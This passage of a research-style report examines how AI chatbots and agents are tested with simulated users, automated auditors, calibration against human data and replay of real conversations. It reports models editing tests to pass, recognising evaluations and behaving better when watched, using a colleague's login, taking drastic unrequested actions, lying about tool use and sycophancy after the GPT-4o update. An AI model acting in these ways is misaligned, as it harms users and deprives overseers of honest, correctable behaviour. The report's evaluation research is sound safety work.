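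Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD, and the chatbots' replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues then took the user's message just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, rewrote it more calmly and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning. In a second experiment they rewrote the chatbot's bad reply instead, and its later replies were still slightly safer five exchanges later.

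The comparison between chatbots depends on which models play the user and score the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, and GPT-5 came second with 3.02. When GPT-5 was the simulated user and judge, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead didn't come from being tested by models from its own developer. But they compared its new score with the other chatbots' old ones, so the check doesn't show how the ranking would look if GPT-5 had tested all nine.

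### How often real users would meet a failure

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor", because 30 profiles can't cover everyone who talks to a chatbot about their mental health. The term suits the kinds of failure they found, since real users will probably run into others. It doesn't suit how often the failures occurred, because a simulated user who is trying to provoke a bad reply may get one more often than a person who wants help.

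To estimate how often a chatbot fails in real use, researchers have to reweight the test results by how common each type of user is in real conversations. Belli and colleagues' test has 100 personas, and clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot mishandles 20% of the high-risk conversations, 10% of the medium-risk ones, 5% of the low-risk ones and none of the no-risk ones. Suppose also that the first three groups make up 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.5% of real conversations. The chatbot would then fail in 10.5% of test conversations but 0.135% of real ones, nearly 80 times less often. That would still be 13,500 failures in ten million real conversations. The calculation assumes that each persona gets bad replies as often as real people of that type do, which only real conversations can confirm.

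Failure rates also depend on how researchers count failures. Mock and colleagues' 106 scenarios each had about nine versions, 983 in total, in which the teenager behaved differently. They counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version. By this rule, 18 chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, or 24.9% when a prompt told them that the user was a teenager and how to respond safely. If a chatbot had a 5% chance of failing in each of nine independent conversations, it would fail in at least one 37% of the time. The versions of a scenario aren't independent, because they share their openings, but the rates for single versions do look lower. Without the prompt, chatbots failed 19.9% of the time when the teenager accepted an offer of help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

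Mock and colleagues' comparisons between versions are easier to defend than the rates, because the versions are identical until the simulated teenager's behaviour changes. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's refusal instead of accepting it, failures on the rule against diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 percentage points. The prompt only reduced that rise to 9.9 points. Real teenagers who push back probably also get more diagnoses, though how many more will depend on how they push back.

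### What clinicians' realism ratings can show

Clinicians usually judge whether a simulated patient is realistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations from an earlier version of the VERA-MH test, which had ten profiles. The prompt gave each simulated user a level of suicide risk and a level of disclosure (how openly the user would discuss that risk). Clinicians who hadn't seen the prompts judged both levels from the conversation.

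Their judgement of risk matched the prompt in 71.6% of ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they saw less risk than the prompt called for, so the test probably contained fewer high-risk conversations than its designers intended. Their ratings of disclosure matched the prompt only 36.5% of the time, about as often as random labels would with three levels to choose from. A developer therefore couldn't have used that version to find out whether a chatbot misses people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, which is one of the main reasons to vary disclosure.

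The clinicians rated the simulated users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for how realistically they presented as people with mental-health concerns, and 2.9 for how realistically they communicated. The most common complaint was repetition. Bentley and colleagues have since given the simulated users a record of what they have already said. Belli and colleagues report that early versions also wrote polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, until they were given new instructions to leave if they were no longer getting anything useful.

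Weilnhammer and colleagues got a higher average, 4.15 out of 5, from 27 doctors. This may be partly because the doctors saw one message and one reply at a time, so they couldn't have noticed a user repeating herself. All the messages were simulated, so nobody knows what score real ones would have received. The doctors also weren't necessarily experts on mental illness. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were family doctors, three had no specialism and one was an anaesthetist.

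A study can also collect too few ratings to tell two simulators apart. Before their main study, Mock and colleagues had four clinicians compare two models playing the teenager, giving 24 ratings across ten conversations. They rated GPT-5.6 Terra "very realistic" seven times out of 12 and GPT-5.4 Mini four times out of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing Terra did no harm, since both models scored well, but no adolescent checked whether either model wrote like a teenager.

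A more basic problem with asking clinicians is that their experience comes from conversations in which a professional asks the questions and decides when to press for an answer. Someone talking to a chatbot may start with a homework question, mention a breakup in passing and never say anything that would appear in a case report. Many people also hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians, so clinicians have the least experience with the people who are hardest to detect.

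In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from 516 published psychotherapy cases. Each simulated patient has a map of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another, such as anxiety making it hard to concentrate. They trained the simulator in conversations with a model playing a therapist. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated them as more authentic than those of earlier simulators. This is good evidence that SimAI could help trainees practise interviewing. Li and colleagues also used it to find safety failures in long chatbot conversations. The ratings are much weaker evidence that it is realistic there, because nobody is conducting an interview.

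A high rating from a clinician shows that the symptoms fit together and that a professional could imagine a person writing the message. That is enough to take a failure seriously. Researchers could ask people who have used a chatbot during a crisis to judge whether a simulated user talks to it as real people do.

### Automated auditors

Developers also use simulated users to look for dangerous behaviour unrelated to the user's health, such as lying or sabotage. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this search with two models besides the one under test. One, the auditor, reads a short description of what to look for, invents a situation and plays the user. If the tested model tries to open a file or run a program, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. The other model, the judge,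 then scores the transcript. SIM-VAIL runs on Petri, and Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

One of these audits looks for cheating. The auditor asks the model for help with a program that fails a test and tells it not to change the test, which no correct program could pass. The audit shows whether the model admits this or quietly edits the test.

Because the auditor can go back, one audit may contain several versions of a conversation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures: whether a behaviour occurred in any version, whether it occurred in the last one, and how often it occurred on average across versions. The first figure suits a claim that a behaviour is possible. The average is closer to a frequency, but only for situations the auditor invented.

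### Models that notice the test

A tested model may also recognise that the user is artificial and behave better than it would with a real person. This problem, called evaluation awareness, can undermine an audit even if the simulated user behaves exactly as a person would. The simplest measure of it is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These figures may be too low, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

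The realism win rate is meant to capture what models can notice but don't mention. A judge model reads an audit transcript and a real one, and picks the one it thinks is real. The win rate is how often it wrongly picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), ordinary Petri audits for cheating won only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code to copy from raised the win rate to 32.8%. The tested model didn't cheat significantly more or less often as a result. That is mildly reassuring, but Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that it is, or isn't, being tested.

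A model can recognise a test from its setting or its task. Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined these separately. They copied the tools and instructions of real coding software, then had their auditor recreate ordinary tasks from the institute's own work. Most models did no better than chance at telling these recreations from the original sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. But all the models tested in this way could still pick out the sabotage scenarios. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

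If a task would make a model suspect a test even in real use, its behaviour in a test with that task may still be representative of real use. There is some evidence that real requests can raise this suspicion. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. A chatbot could therefore treat a conversation with a person in crisis as a test. In a small check with real harmful requests, however, Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model voiced such suspicions only about 1% of the time.

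Making each message more realistic isn't enough to make a simulated chat with a vulnerable user realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an auditor that could get help from a second model based on real chat messages. The win rate for first messages rose from 23% to 47%, but whole conversations became no more realistic. The harmful topic and the neatness of the story often appeared in the judge's reasoning. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, the topic still appeared in its reasoning, but a neat story rarely did. The neat story is therefore probably a real difference between simulated and human conversations, and doctors who read one exchange at a time couldn't have seen it.

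In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real coding session at a natural point and have an auditor play the programmer for up to three more exchanges, so most of the conversation is real. These audits had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they continued and 29% for audits invented from scratch. In 900 continued audits, a model expressed uncertainty about whether it was in a test only five times. Much of what the judge read was real, so the win rate doesn't show that the auditor behaved as the programmer would have. But the tested model saw the same real opening, so there is good reason to think it noticed little sign of a test.

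In one scenario, a model's own login fails while a colleague's is in a nearby file. Models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, depending on the model. These figures are closer to real-world frequencies than most audit results are, because the sessions came from many real projects. But to estimate how often models do this in practice, a company would also need to know how often its models come across a colleague's login.

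### Two readings of a more realistic audit

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, make the auditor revise what it writes. The method repeats these steps at every turn:

1. The auditor drafts four possible messages or tool results.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft for anything that looks like a test, and the auditor rewrites it. This happens twice.
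3. The copy compares the drafts in pairs, and the auditor uses the one that looks most like real use.

The revised audits were more realistic for all four models, but the behaviour they brought out changed in different directions.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, revised audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
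| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing for much longer ordinary audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30. For the three models they tested this way, the worst version of the conversation in each long audit was more concerning than the single revised one, though less realistic. This comparison favours the long audits because they typically had five to nine versions to choose from. If each version had a 10% chance of a serious failure, eight independent versions would include at least one failure 57% of the time. The result is a good reason to use long audits to search for failures, but it doesn't show that realism makes models behave better.

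GPT-5.5's results are harder to interpret, because its concerning behaviour fell even compared with ordinary audits under the same 30-turn limit. One reading is that making the audits more realistic removed an artefact. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when it had documented evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had no person it could reach. The revised audits never produced that combination, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels.

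The other explanation is that the auditor stopped probing. When GPT-5.5 acted as critic, only about 9% of its criticisms took the purpose of the audit into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted furthest from their instructions. Drift can't be the whole explanation, because concerning behaviour also fell in the audits that kept to their instructions. But an auditor can stay on the subject and still stop applying the pressure that produced the concerning behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini in which realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. That result has the same two possible explanations, because an auditor that nudges less is also probing less.

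Both readings are probably partly right for GPT-5.5. An employee could order an AI system to ignore fraud on a weekend when nobody else is available, so the ordinary audits found behaviour that could happen. The revised audits suggest that this behaviour wouldn't happen in more typical circumstances.

Making the audits more realistic had the opposite effect on Sonnet 4.6. Ordinary audits tended to make the harmful request obvious, and the model refused. The revised audits placed the harm inside routine work or built up to it gradually, and the model complied more often. A developer who ran only the ordinary audits would have missed these failures.

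Researchers can test the two readings. After finding a failure in a contrived audit, they can list the details that seem to have caused it, such as the blunt order and the lack of anyone to ask. They then rebuild the scene with realistic files, tools and messages but keep those details. If the failure persists, the contrived setting didn't cause it. If it disappears, it was probably an artefact of that setting, provided someone has checked that the auditor included every detail on the list.

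## Checking and correcting stand-in results with real data

A developer can still use simulated users that give the wrong figure if real people answer some of the same questions. The developer can then measure the simulation's average error and remove it. This is called statistical calibration, and its best-known form is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Unlike simply replacing people with a model, calibration doesn't require researchers to assume that the model's errors are harmless. But the model mustn't have been trained on the answers used to measure its error.

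### Measuring the error and removing it

Suppose a company has 5,200 replies from its support chatbot and wants to know how often users would follow the advice in them.

1. It picks 200 replies at random and asks a different person about each one.
2. It has a language model play a user and answer the same question about all 5,200.
3. It compares the two sets of answers on the 200 shared replies. People would follow the advice 43% of the time and simulated users 58%, so the simulation is 15 points too high.
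4. It applies this correction to the other 5,000 replies, where the simulated average is 60%:

0.60 + (0.43 − 0.58) = 0.45.

Even a badly biased simulation need not bias the result, because the 200 replies were chosen at random, so the simulation's error on them is a fair estimate of its error on the rest. That would not be true if the company had picked the 200 shortest replies.

The same sum can be read as an adjustment to the human average. Simulated users were slightly less willing to follow the 200 shared replies than the others (0.58 against 0.60). This suggests that the draw happened to include some less convincing replies, so the human figure of 0.43 is probably a little low. The company can choose how much of that hint to accept by setting a weight, λ:

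corrected estimate = 0.43 + λ × (0.60 − 0.58).

A weight of 1 gives 0.45, as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight depends mainly on r, the correlation between human and simulated answers to the same items. If r is 0.5, the best weight here is about 0.48 and the estimate is 0.44. With the best weight,

variance = Var(Y)/n × (1 − r² × N/(N + n)),

where Y is a human answer, n the number of shared items and N the number of items with only a simulated answer. For r = 0.5, the last factor is 1 − 0.25 × 5,000/5,200 = 0.76. The 200 people are then worth 200/0.76, or about 263, and the margin of error falls from 6.9 points to 6.0. Simulating millions more answers would raise the 263 only to 267.

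A weak simulator adds little, and the unweighted correction (λ = 1) can make things worse. The table shows how many people the 200 are worth if human and simulated answers vary equally:

| Correlation (r) | With the best weight | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 | 109 |
| 0.3 | 219 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 192 |
| 0.7 | 378 | 313 |
| 0.9 | 904 | 833 |

The unweighted correction includes all of the simulation's random error, so it improves the estimate only if r is above about 0.52. At r = 0.3, the company would get a better estimate without the simulated answers.

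In practice, the company has to estimate the best weight from the same 200 people. When the sample is small and the simulator is weak, the estimated weight is mostly noise, and even the weighted correction can give a slightly worse result than the human answers alone. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) recommends estimating the weight on one half of the human answers and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves.

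### Planning a study with people and simulations

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses this method to plan experiments. Human participants provide the standard, and simulated ones count only for as much information as they add. The gains so far have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

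With a correlation of 0.35, the company's 200 people would give about the same precision as 227 people without the simulation. At $5 a person, that would save roughly $130, which may not cover the cost of the time spent building the simulation. Van Loon and Kanopka give a more favorable example, in which $5,000 buys 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which together give about the precision of 1,900 people. But they invented the data, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 between predictions and answers. A team could find out which of these cases it is in by running a small pilot.

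In an experiment, researchers should correct each group separately, because the simulation's error may depend on the treatment. In the earlier example of user drift, simulated users' distress averaged 5.0 with version A of a chatbot and 3.8 with version B. If people average 4.0 with both, the errors are +1.0 and −0.2. Subtracting each error from its own group's average removes the false difference between versions, while applying a single correction to both groups would not.

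The method also works for simulated conversations if each item is a task that both people and simulated users attempt. But the tasks that are hard for people must also be hard for the simulated users. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between simulated patients' success at naming conditions and that of people, so a correction based on those simulated patients would add almost nothing.

Hullman and colleagues also point out that a team needs a fair number of human answers to estimate the simulation's error reliably, and by then it may have enough to answer its question without the simulation. Calibration makes most sense when human answers are expensive, the simulator is accurate and a slightly narrower margin of error would change the decision.

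### What the correction leaves uncorrected

Calibration moves an estimate towards the behaviour of the people who supplied the human answers. If the 200 people were crowdworkers, 0.45 is an estimate for crowdworkers. Perhaps 60% of the chatbot's actual users would follow its advice, because they come to it upset and want to be told what to do. If so, the correction moved the estimate away from the truth, since the uncorrected simulation had also given 60%.

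Guerdan and colleagues combine calibration with reweighting for studies whose human sample differs from the target population. According to Hullman and colleagues, the resulting estimate remains valid if either the model of who takes part or the model of how people answer is right. However, an unmeasured effect modifier can still bias it.

The correction is also weaker when participants submit a chatbot's answers as their own. Suppose 30% of the 200 participants paste in chatbot answers that match the simulated ones. The apparent human average rises to 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.475, and the unweighted estimate rises from 0.45 to almost 0.50.

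A small set of shared replies also can't show whether the simulation overstates or understates the danger from rare harms. If one reply in 10,000 endangers somebody, 200 shared replies will almost certainly include none. Only the product's real use produces enough conversations to measure harms this rare.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can study records of how people use their existing products. To make this less intrusive, they can remove names and account details automatically, have a model label the conversations and report only totals. These records still don't cover everyone. In its recent work with ChatGPT logs, OpenAI left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed this use of their data. A person in crisis might well choose a temporary chat, so these exclusions could remove some of the most important conversations.

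An unreleased model has no logs of real use, but its developer can replay old conversations with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour, and these counts are used to forecast how common each kind will be after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real conversations to check the forecast.

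Replay partly solves the problem of unrealistic simulated users, because real people wrote the messages. It also gives the tested model few signs that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for three releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some errors were far larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

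| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The replay correctly predicted a large rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that emotional reliance would fall slightly, to 1,060 cases per ten million replies, but the rate rose to 3,210, two and a half times its earlier level.

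The replay predicted the direction of change better than a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It was right in 20 of 27 cases, against 16 for the difficult prompts. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, it was right in 12, against 7 for the difficult prompts. But a developer learns which rates have changed that much only after the release.

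Overall, the replay was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The replay came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most, so it seems more useful for warning of big changes than for predicting exact rates. After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes, the team improved the replay and revised its forecasts. The original forecasts were not clearly better than either alternative.

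Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and ChatGPT, which engineers can reduce. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the software had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Coding agents are harder to copy because they read files and run programs. The researchers had a model imitate the results of these actions. When the model could consult the original session, the code and past results, a judge could no longer tell replayed sessions from real ones.

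A forecast could match the measured outcome and still give the wrong rate of harm, because the same kind of AI grader produced both figures. If it misses half the replies that encourage emotional reliance, both figures can be half the true rate. Replay also stops after one reply. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement in early trials with more turns, but they were forecasting what the model writes, and a replay can't show how a person would react to it.

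Replaying real conversations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, so developers still need simulated users and other tests that deliberately search for failures.

Outsiders can't use a company's logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Outsiders can therefore use public logs to question a company's claim about a large change, but not to check a precise rate.

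### Field tests and gradual releases

In a field test, people use a system for their own purposes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes one in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), alongside tests that use fixed prompts and tests in which people try to break the system. NIST calls the field test's conditions "pseudo-real world". Participants know they are in a study, but they ask about a meal they might cook or a trip they might take.

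*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The example results from NIST (2025) show that fixed prompts can overstate or understate risk. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, a meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts but 2.80 with field testers. An application that discusses television series without spoilers scored 2.29 with fixed prompts and 4.29 with field testers. The meal planner's fixed prompts consisted of only eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs, one of which asked for them as raw as possible, so it isn't surprising that ordinary users' results differed.

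Field testers and trained annotators also saw different levels of risk. The meal planner scored 2.03 based on the testers' answers and 3.56 based on the annotators' labels. For the television application, the testers' score was higher (5.00 against 3.58). The two groups answered different questions, so neither score can be used to correct the other. A field test that collects only participants' opinions could miss problems they didn't notice.

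In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of its users, watches what happens and then expands access. If the developer picks those users at random and keeps the others on the old version, the release is a randomized experiment on the target population. It may still be too small to detect rare harms, and someone who is harmed may stop using the product, which looks the same in the logs as losing interest.

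Incident reports from users, families or doctors can reveal what happened after a conversation ended. One well-documented report is enough to show that a harm can occur, but even fifty don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Publicity can also increase reporting without any change in the product. A developer can use the reports to decide what to look for in the logs and what to ask a random sample of users about.

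### When real users approved of a worse chatbot

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

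OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests didn't prevent this. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

The live comparison studied ChatGPT's real users in their ordinary lives, but it didn't measure everything OpenAI needed to know. Ratings, preferences and usage show whether people like a chatbot, and OpenAI also needed to know whether it was good for them. Someone who is furious with a friend may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes their side, then regret the resulting argument a week later. A larger sample would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it still wouldn't have shown whether the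 chatbot was good for them.

The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A live comparison based partly on the same ratings was therefore poorly suited to detecting the sycophancy, much as a simulated user can't properly test an assistant that was trained with that same simulated user.

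The experts' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, so they can't be fully credited with finding the problem. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A test for sycophancy could have measured what the testers only vaguely suspected, but the release process didn't include one. OpenAI has since said that it will add one, and that it will block releases over such concerns even when live comparisons look good. It also plans to let interested users try some versions early. Those volunteers may notice more than other users do, but they are likely to be enthusiasts.

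### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table shows the minimum evidence needed from real users, or from the actual raters and overseers, to support each kind of claim. A team that can't get this evidence should make a weaker claim. Users' approval doesn't count as evidence of safety for harms they may not recognise.

| Claim | Role of the stand-in | Least real-user evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
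| A dangerous reply is possible | User | None, if a real user could plausibly send the same messages |
| AI could help an attacker | User | None is obtainable. Test volunteers with different skills and amounts of time, and limit the claim to people like them |
| System A fails less often than system B | User | Conversations with both systems on a random subset of tasks, with people from each main user group |
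| The system helps on average | Person affected | A randomized trial that includes the groups expected to respond most differently |
| The system helps by a certain amount | Person affected | A randomized trial in the target population, or in a sample that researchers can reweight to match it. Simulated answers may only add precision |
| Replies are factually correct | Rater | None from users. Experts should check a random sample, including replies that cheaper raters passed |
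| People find replies acceptable | Rater | Ratings from a random sample of the target population, reported by group |
| Overseers catch a certain share of errors | Overseer | Some of the actual overseers, working under normal conditions on outputs with known errors, plus their false alarm rate on sound work |
| A common failure has a certain rate | User | A replay of recent real conversations, with people checking some of the labels, and a comparison with logs after release |
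| A serious harm is rarer than a certain rate | Person affected | Follow-up of enough randomly chosen users, including vulnerable ones, to set that limit. If none is harmed, this takes about three divided by the rate |
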